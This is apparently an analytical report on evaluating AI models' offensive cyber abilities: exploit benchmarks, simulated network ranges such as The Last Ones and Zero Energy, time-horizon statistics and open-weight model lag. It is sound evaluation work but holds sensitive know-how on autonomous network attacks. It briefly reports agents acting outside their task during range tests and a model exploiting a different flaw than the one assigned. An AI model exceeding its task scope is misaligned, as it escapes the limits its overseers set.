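On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, would reach this level. On September 1, it announced that Astra had done so. OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities closely follows the condition about zero-days, so the claim to check is that Astra meets that condition.

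Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under OpenAI's scoring, this means Astra reached code execution on each of the 41 flaws in at least one of five attempts. The benchmark tests whether a model can write working exploits without help, but not whether it can find zero-days, because other people had already found and fixed these flaws. It also covers only one system, V8.

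OpenAI also warns that Astra's recall of known flaws may have inflated its score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw in V8 and used that to take control. The grader gave Astra credit because it checks what the model achieved, not which flaw it used.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on this set of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

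The 100% and 39% figures probably count different things, so memory may not explain the whole fall. The 39.0% can't be the share of the 20 flaws that Astra exploited at least once, because that share would be a multiple of 5%. The new score also can't include credit for every step, as the old one did. Nearly all models reach the flawed code when they have the patch, which would earn them at least one step in 16, or about 6%, yet Sol scored only 5.5%.

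Most likely, 39.0% is the average success rate of single attempts, while the 100% counts the best of five attempts. In that case, Astra must have exploited at least eight of the 20 flaws. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Either way, the result is good evidence that Astra can write exploits it has never seen, but often fails to.

Astra's task in these runs was to exploit flaws that were already public, but it also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. It could not have recalled these from memory, and they are directly relevant to the part of the definition about unknown flaws. However, two flaws in a single engine are little evidence about other systems or the range of severity.

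OpenAI's experts tested the condition more fully by asking Astra to find and exploit new flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The experts could stop the model for safety reasons but could not offer ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defenses and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to write an exploit for the operating system that gives an ordinary account administrator rights.

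These two results are the strongest part of OpenAI's case because they combine unknown flaws, hardened targets and work without human guidance. They do not show whether Astra could do the same in "many" systems. OpenAI does not name the products or give a success rate, and the operating-system exploit requires the attacker to have an account on the machine.

In another internal test, OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges involving software similar to what the company itself uses. All but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. Astra's ten solutions covered three kinds of software, which gives some idea of its breadth. But OpenAI describes these programs as a first layer of defense with stronger barriers behind them, so they are not clearly "hardened critical systems".

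The meaning of "hardened" is unclear here too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports serious zero-days in real products but no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into targets that they considered hardened. Both findings can be correct if the two groups define the word differently. OpenAI's decision seems reasonable as a precaution, especially since the company had to delay parts of Astra's development to meet its own requirements. But the published evidence does not fully support it as a factual claim about many critical systems at all levels of severity.

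These exploit tests don't establish whether a model meets the other condition, carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish. OpenAI did not need to show this, because meeting either condition is enough.

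## Attacks on simulated company networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of only one program or machine, so taking over a company's network also requires moving from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. Researchers test this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. Much of the public evidence comes from AISI, which has run models from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra on its ranges. Scores rose quickly in 2026, but AISI often gives each model only 10 or 12 attempts, so some differences between models are much less certain than they look.

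### What a range adds to a puzzle

A CTF puzzle usually has one target. In a range, a model may find a password on one machine that it can't use until it reaches another machine hours later, so it has to remember that it has the password. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes Irregular's own test of long attacks, gives other examples of what an attacker must track, such as how security software on one machine affects what is possible elsewhere. Irregular finds that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix their own mistakes.

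Long attacks also require much more reliability, so a small improvement at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ended the attack, the model would finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%.

A mistake rarely ends an attack on a range, because the model can detect that a step has failed and try something else. The GPT-4 agents of 2024, however, often repeated attacks that had already failed. A model has many more chances to get stuck this way on a range than in a short puzzle.

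### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, or subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must find a chain of weaknesses that experts built into it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, though its estimate in an earlier study was 14.

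Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but it involves industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. Neither range has defenders, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

AISI reports how often a model completes each range and how many steps it completes on average. The average is more useful for weaker models, which would otherwise all score zero.

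### More tokens, more steps

AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt got past the third.

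The best single attempt on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The model had therefore done 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, measured in human time, so average step counts make the models look closer to finishing than they were.

The study also found that progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, much as it did on AISI's shorter tasks:

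average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here b is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase in the token budget, and a sets the starting level. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of steps by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains leveling off. Anyone who can pay for the extra tokens can get this improvement without technical skill.

Further gains still take many more tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million, which makes b about 6. If that trend had continued, the model would have needed nearly 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, almost 400 times the largest budget AISI used. Nobody knows whether the trend would have continued that far, but the calculation suggests that larger budgets alone would not soon have led to reliable takeovers of the network, and that a better model was needed.

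### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with the same cap of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single attempt by any of the seven earlier models. The three complete attacks raised this average. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged overall.

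Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in those first tests. It got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) compared GPT-5.5's first result, two completions in ten attempts, with Mythos Preview's three. AISI later reported three in ten for GPT-5.5 as well.

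### What ten attempts can show

One complete attack proves that a model can carry one out, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it will succeed.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Take a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts. If its true rate were about 7%, it would do that well or better only 2.5% of the time. If its true rate were about 65%, it would do that badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 7% to 65%. These are the intervals for the first two models to complete AISI's ranges:

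| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

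Three completions in ten runs and two in ten are too close to show which model is better. AISI would need to run each model roughly 300 times to have a good chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 20% one. The completions are therefore weak evidence for Axios's claim that OpenAI was close behind Anthropic. The claim may be right, but these results would also be unsurprising if one model were twice as good as the other.

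Even the rise from three to six completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If the versions were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The designers did not deliberately include a route for the attacker.

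The network has three separately managed groups of Windows machines and accounts, for corporate work, administration and research. Its protections include security software on the machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a special workstation for administrators. Each model started on a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords for the company's accounts. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain administrator control of the research group's Windows systems.

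GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. Headlines mostly gave the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Some reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers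 would have needed.

AISI was as impressed by how the Astra models got in as by their scores. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of behavior on its earlier ranges, though those ranges had planted weaknesses and may not have required it.

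Twelve successes in 12 attempts are far more informative than three in ten. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding 12 times in a row is p¹². That chance is below 5% when p is below about 78%, so we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is above about 78%. The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra, or 66% if the interrupted run is counted as a failure, which would be harsh.

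These bounds apply only to Zero Energy as AISI set it up. Repeating the attack 12 times shows that the result was not luck, but all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they provide very little evidence of how the success rate would vary across other well-protected companies.

The set-up also favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. Zorz reports that AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they did not work well inside the simulation. That may matter, since attackers often move through a network by collecting passwords. The machines lacked the security patches released from September 2026 onward.

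The models had another advantage because AISI misconfigured a router. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let them reach protected internal services directly. Thesis9 reports that AISI described this as effectively a position of "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold inside. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a fairly well-protected network from within, but it does not show that they could have got inside.

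Real attackers often start with a stolen password, which the models did not have, so giving the models a foothold is partly justified. AISI plans to include two starting points in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one inside it, to test breaking in separately from attacking from within.

Some of the simplifications could have made the task harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, so it had fewer possible ways in. AISI also did not test how much a more elaborate scaffold, a larger budget or a human expert could have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

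AISI paused its riskiest tests in August 2026 after some agents acted outside their task. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which OpenAI notes that AISI had deliberately allowed in earlier range tests. This change may affect comparisons between years. It probably made the task harder for the Astra models, since they could not download tools or look anything up.

AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of the Astra models, especially the condition about carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The models' original research fits that condition well, but it is more debatable whether the target was hardened enough, given the missing Windows protections and the accidental way in.

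### An open-weight model on the newer ranges

A week later, AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI had released in October 2026 and whose weights anyone could download from November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, the strongest closed model in June. The tests used Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did not refuse any requests.

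The comparison uses Zero Energy and two ranges of intermediate difficulty. Doing Life simulates a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine and some weaker login methods disabled. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can attack only one deliberately vulnerable website. The machines behind the website have up-to-date patches, and their accounts have fewer permissions.

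Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the number of completed attacks, shown here beside the Zero Energy results of the two Astra models:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | – | – |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |

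The completions don't establish whether Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 were equally good or one was better. On Doing Life, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 25 percentage points in favor of Mythos 5 to more than 40 in favor of Kimi. AISI acknowledges that it can't rule out modest differences with so few attempts.

The step counts are stronger evidence that the models are comparable. On average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of Doing Life and Mythos 5 reached step 19. Their average performance was also similar on the advanced version, where Mythos 5's best attempt reached step 21.

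The gap between these two models and the Astra models on Zero Energy is too large to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro were equally good, the chance of one succeeding 12 times and the other failing 12 times would be less than one in a million.

AISI's conclusion that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can take over a well-secured network with no known weaknesses is a little too strong. Twelve failures in 12 attempts put a model's true success rate below about 22%, with 95% confidence. A model that succeeded in one attempt out of ten would still fail 12 times in a row about 28% of the time, and that success rate might be enough for an attacker who could retry without being noticed. The results would be more worrying, however, if either model had come close to completing an attack.

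Doing Life is probably the more relevant result for most companies. A successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, so an attack would still be inexpensive after a few failed runs. The range contains a planted route and no defenders, and a real attacker could not count on either. But people can now download a model that sometimes works around antivirus software and takes over a small network. Only closed models had reached that level a few months earlier.

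### Tests on real products

Each of AISI's ranges is a single artificial network. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). With this many challenges, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it was measured across many targets rather than through repeated attempts on one.

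Irregular groups the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are a poor guide to which of those challenges are harder for a model. Sol's score hardly changes between Easy and Hard. The Elite group seems different, since neither model solved any challenge in it.

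Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used database program and wrote an exploit that let it run its own instructions on the server. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest. Astra also took control of part of a common browser, though Irregular had switched off its sandbox. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

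That conclusion is compatible with Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy. AISI's range was well protected by the standards of earlier tests, but it lacked some protections and accidentally gave the models a head start. *FrontierCyber* also includes individual products whose makers may have spent years removing flaws, and attacking one of them is a different task from finding a way through a network.

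*CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's test of long attacks, is closer to AISI's ranges. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds new environments and keeps them private, so that models can't have memorized the answers. Some scenarios include simulated employees who may or may not believe a deceptive message, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. On average, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and Sol in 27%. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

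This is some evidence that Astra can carry out a long attack in an environment that reacts to it. However, Irregular does not say how quickly or forcefully the simulated defenses respond, and it acknowledges that they can't fully reproduce real defenders. The company also measured evasion, or avoiding detection, in a separate set of short tasks. Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%, even though Astra was far better at breaking in.

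## Measuring by human working time, from GPT-2 to 2026

None of the tests described so far can usefully compare GPT-2 with the models of 2026. On Cybench, for example, GPT-2 would almost certainly score zero, while a strong recent model scores close to the maximum. To put both on one scale, researchers rate each task by how long it takes a human expert, then estimate each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In studies of hacking tasks, this horizon rose from seconds or less for GPT-2 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. The recent part of this trend is fairly well supported, but the early part depends on three old models and on how researchers chose to score them.

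### From exam scores to time horizons

The method comes from the design of exams. If two students take different exams, their marks don't show who is better, because one exam may have been harder. Item response theory, a branch of statistics, deals with this by giving each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty β on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

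When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The number a determines how steeply the chance falls as the questions get harder.

Exam designers work out both θ and β from the students' answers. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, instead used the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. They work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. If t is the time an expert needs for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the formula becomes

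P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Each doubling of a task's length counts as one step in difficulty. Researchers run the model on many tasks and find the values of h and a that best fit its successes and failures.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a is 0.6. A 30-minute task is one step easier, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%. On a two-hour task it is about 35%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.3 steps, and halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. The gap was similar for the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

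A horizon of one hour refers to human working time, and the method ignores how long the model takes. A model with this horizon can still complete some longer tasks. In this example, it would have about a 14% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

METR's 170 tasks were mostly ordinary software work. To get any result for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the researchers had to write 66 tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

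Doublings of human working time seem to add unequal amounts of difficulty, although the formula treats them as equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's later results for 26 models on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result concerns software tasks, but if hacking tasks follow the same pattern, some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from models crossing the range where extra minutes add little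 difficulty.

The scale also depends on whose working time it uses. Outside contractors hired by METR to fix problems in its own code took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If every task's time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend is distorted only if the error factor differs between short and long tasks.

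### Sean Peters's study of 2025

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to hacking. Peters, a software engineer, paid for the study personally and called it a rough research note. It used five collections of tasks, three of them made up of CTF puzzles:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time per task | Where the times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
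| CyBashBench (short command-line tasks) | 200 | up to 30 seconds | Peters timed some and estimated the rest |
| NL2Bash (turning English requests into commands) | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | estimates made with an AI model's help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | estimates made with an AI model's help |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | estimates made with an AI model's help |
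| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | mostly the fastest team in the original contest |

Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 15 times on InterCode-CTF and 25 times on the harder puzzles. The best model had a 50% horizon of six minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019.

OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than two larger models, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters found no problems in the records and thought luck was the most likely reason, since each model had only one attempt and few tasks were longer than ten minutes. A reader replied that o4-mini also matched or beat o3 on many science and mathematics tests, so its lead may have been real.

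The six-minute horizon was roughly a tenth of what METR had reported for software tasks. One likely cause is the use of contest times, because the fastest team in a hacking competition is much quicker than a typical professional. A puzzle rated at ten minutes might take most experts an hour. Peters had also used the Cybench times to estimate the others, and agreed that this could explain much of the difference. The limit on tool use probably lowered the horizon as well, since DeepSeek v4 Flash needed far more tool calls than the limit allowed to do well on Cybench in 2026.

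Contamination would have had the opposite effect. Peters was nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data, and several times caught models searching the web for published solutions before restricting their network access.

### The Lyptus study of 2026

Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that two grants helped the project grow into Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. Lyptus published a larger study in 2026, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long its 291 tasks take. The tasks came from Peters's original five collections plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym (Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*), so puzzles were no longer the only source of the longer tasks.

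Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3 Codex had one of 3.1 hours, both with a budget of two million tokens per task. GPT-2's was about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024.

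Opus 4.6's horizon is 32 times as long as Peters's best figure, although the model came out only about ten months after o4-mini. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon would a little more than triple in ten months. The remaining factor of roughly ten must come mostly from differences between the two studies in tasks, human times and limits on the models. Plotting both studies on one graph would make progress look far faster than either found.

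### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the scale

The two studies differ even more about the old models. Peters found that horizons had doubled every five months since 2019, while Lyptus found a doubling every 9.8 months over the same period. The newest models Lyptus tested were far above Peters's trend, which alone should have made growth look faster. Lyptus's slower rate must therefore come from its much longer horizons for the early models.

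By a rough calculation, if the horizon was six minutes in 2025 and had doubled every five months since GPT-2 XL's release in November 2019, it would have started at a few hundredths of a second. Lyptus reports a horizon for GPT-2 several hundred times as long. METR's figure of two seconds, for software tasks, lies between them.

No one completes a hacking task in a few hundredths of a second, and the shortest task in Peters's study was rated at half a second. If GPT-2 was anywhere near the trend line, it failed more than half of the shortest tasks, and its estimated horizon came from extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

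GPT-2 could also attempt only a few kinds of task. GPT-2 and GPT-3 only continue a piece of text and were never trained to use tools, so Peters put worked examples before each request and ran both models only on the two command-line collections. Peters gave both models a score of zero on all 190 puzzles without running them, and considered this fair.

The zeros are probably right, since much stronger models such as GPT-3.5 failed at nearly everything in the 2024 experiments at the University of Illinois. But they make up about a third of each old model's results and help determine how steep its curve is. This can move the 50% point, even though that point lies among much shorter tasks.

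A bigger problem is that the short tasks test a different skill from the long ones. In some, the model fills in one missing part of a command, and in others it chooses the right command from four, where guessing is right a quarter of the time. Filling in missing text is close to what GPT-2 was trained to do. The NL2Bash tasks are also not specific to security. GPT-2's horizon therefore mostly reflects its skill with the command line, while the horizon of a 2026 model reflects how well it solves long puzzles and exploits real software.

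For GPT-3, Peters tested davinci-002 instead of the original 2020 model. Kwa and colleagues did the same, explaining that OpenAI had withdrawn the original and advertised davinci-002 as performing equally well. Both plotted davinci-002 at GPT-3's release date. Peters also used gpt-3.5-turbo for GPT-3.5 and plotted it at a date in March 2022. If either replacement is better than the original, the early part of the graph is too high and the long-run growth looks too slow. Outsiders can no longer test this because they can't run the originals. GPT-2 does not have this problem because OpenAI had published its weights, so Peters could run the original 2019 model.

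Lyptus faced the same shortage of old models. Its list has GPT-2 for 2019, GPT-3 for 2020 and GPT-3.5 for 2022, then nothing until Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o in 2024. Lyptus, too, almost certainly used a replacement for GPT-3, because the original had already been withdrawn when METR did its study. Neither Clark nor The Decoder explains whether Lyptus ran GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the puzzles or entered zeros as Peters had. Either way, a horizon of 30 seconds must depend largely on short command-line tasks, because few of the puzzles can be solved that quickly.

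The long-term trend depends heavily on GPT-2's horizon. The rise from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is about 8.6 doublings in 75 months, or one every 8.7 months. (Lyptus's fitted figure is 9.8 months because the newest models lie above its trend line.) Using METR's figure of two seconds for GPT-2 would give about 12.5 doublings over the same period, or one every six months.

If the doubling time since 2019 were six months, most of the claimed acceleration would disappear, because the doubling time since 2024 is only slightly shorter, at 5.7 months. The 5.7-month figure is safer to use because it does not depend on the early models.

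### AISI's estimate and the shortage of long tasks

AISI has made its own estimate from its suite of short cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is not directly comparable with Lyptus's three hours. With the steepness used in the example above, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes.

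In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changed this only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period, and Lyptus estimates 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. These three sets of tasks give similar rates, which is decent evidence that horizons have recently been doubling about twice a year or faster. But in November 2025, AISI's own estimate had been eight months, so its February estimate is more uncertain than the range from 4.1 to 5.0 suggests.

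Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from the trend, but AISI could not tell how much better. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The two models solved nearly all of these on every attempt.

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, researchers need tasks on which it fails more than a fifth of the time. Without them, the formula has no best answer. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours long and the fitted curve is steep enough, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results as well as one of 2,000. The problem also arises with GPT-2, because it fails too many of the shortest tasks.

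AISI needs longer tasks, because more attempts at the same ones would not help. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate, since experts may have to spend days on each and many would fail. On METR's longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time, and METR used only the successful attempts to set the human times. Kwa and colleagues think this made the long tasks look shorter than they are, which would make the models look worse.

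### How the token cap affects the trend

AISI keeps its cap low because without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. A fixed cap also lets AISI compare models from different years on equal terms.

However, a low token cap understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The measured trend therefore applies to small token budgets, and the trend for attackers with large budgets is probably steeper.

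Lyptus measured this effect with GPT-5.3 Codex. Raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased the model's 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

Some of this gain may not come from the tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an anonymous summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so random variation between runs could only add successes.

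If the extra tokens had made no difference and each rerun was an independent second try, the second try alone would have raised the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 8.6. A task that the model had a 29% chance of solving in one try would have a 50% chance of being solved in two. With the steepness from the earlier example, such a task is about 2.8 times as long as one the model has a 50% chance of solving on the first try.

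This calculation probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a model that has failed a task once is more likely than usual to fail it again. Separately, AISI found that giving one model 20 times as many tokens raised its 80% horizon about sixfold. At that rate, five times as many tokens would multiply a horizon by about 2.6, not far below the 3.4 that Lyptus found. The larger token budget therefore probably explains a good part of the jump to 10.5 hours.

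### How far open-weight models trail

The same tests can show how many months open-weight models are behind. Researchers take an open-weight model's score and look up when the best closed models first reached it. Lyptus, AISI and Epoch AI have each made such an estimate for hacking:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, 2026 | GLM-5 | time horizon | 5.7 |
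| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (simulated network) | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch's general index uses a version of the same exam statistics but does not tie difficulty to human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes its score harder to interpret than a number of hours.

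The estimates agree fairly well, given that they use different tests and models. They differ most clearly between short tasks and long attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when new. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has so few of them, but they still suggest that an open-weight model can catch up on separate skills before it can combine them in a long attack.

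Open-weight models may also be further behind in hacking than in overall capability. Epoch AI puts their average lag in overall capability since January 2026 at four months, compared with six to seven months for hacking. The comparison is rough because the hacking figure describes one model in October, while the overall figure is an average over a longer period.

It is less certain whether open-weight models are closing the gap. In July 2026, AISI put them four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than in its 2025 figures. But after testing Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5, which was four months older, AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

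A constant lag in months can mean a large difference in ability. If horizons double every 5.7 months, a model 5.7 months behind the best closed models can handle tasks only half as long as they can. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

A lower price can partly make up for this. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times, which might be the better choice for a short task that it sometimes solves. Repeated runs would be much less useful for a long attack in which the model always stops at the same step.

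## Trials and contests with people

Most of the tests so far don't involve people, or use people's working time only to measure how hard a task is. But many attackers would be people working with a model, and how much the model helps them depends partly on what they can already do. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. They have also entered models in hacking contests. The trials, which used chatbots from 2025 or earlier, found little clear uplift. In 2026, however, agents solved the challenges that almost everyone in one of those trials had failed.

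### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and give both groups the same task and time limit. They might compare how many people finish, how many stages they complete or how long they take. Because the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance, a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

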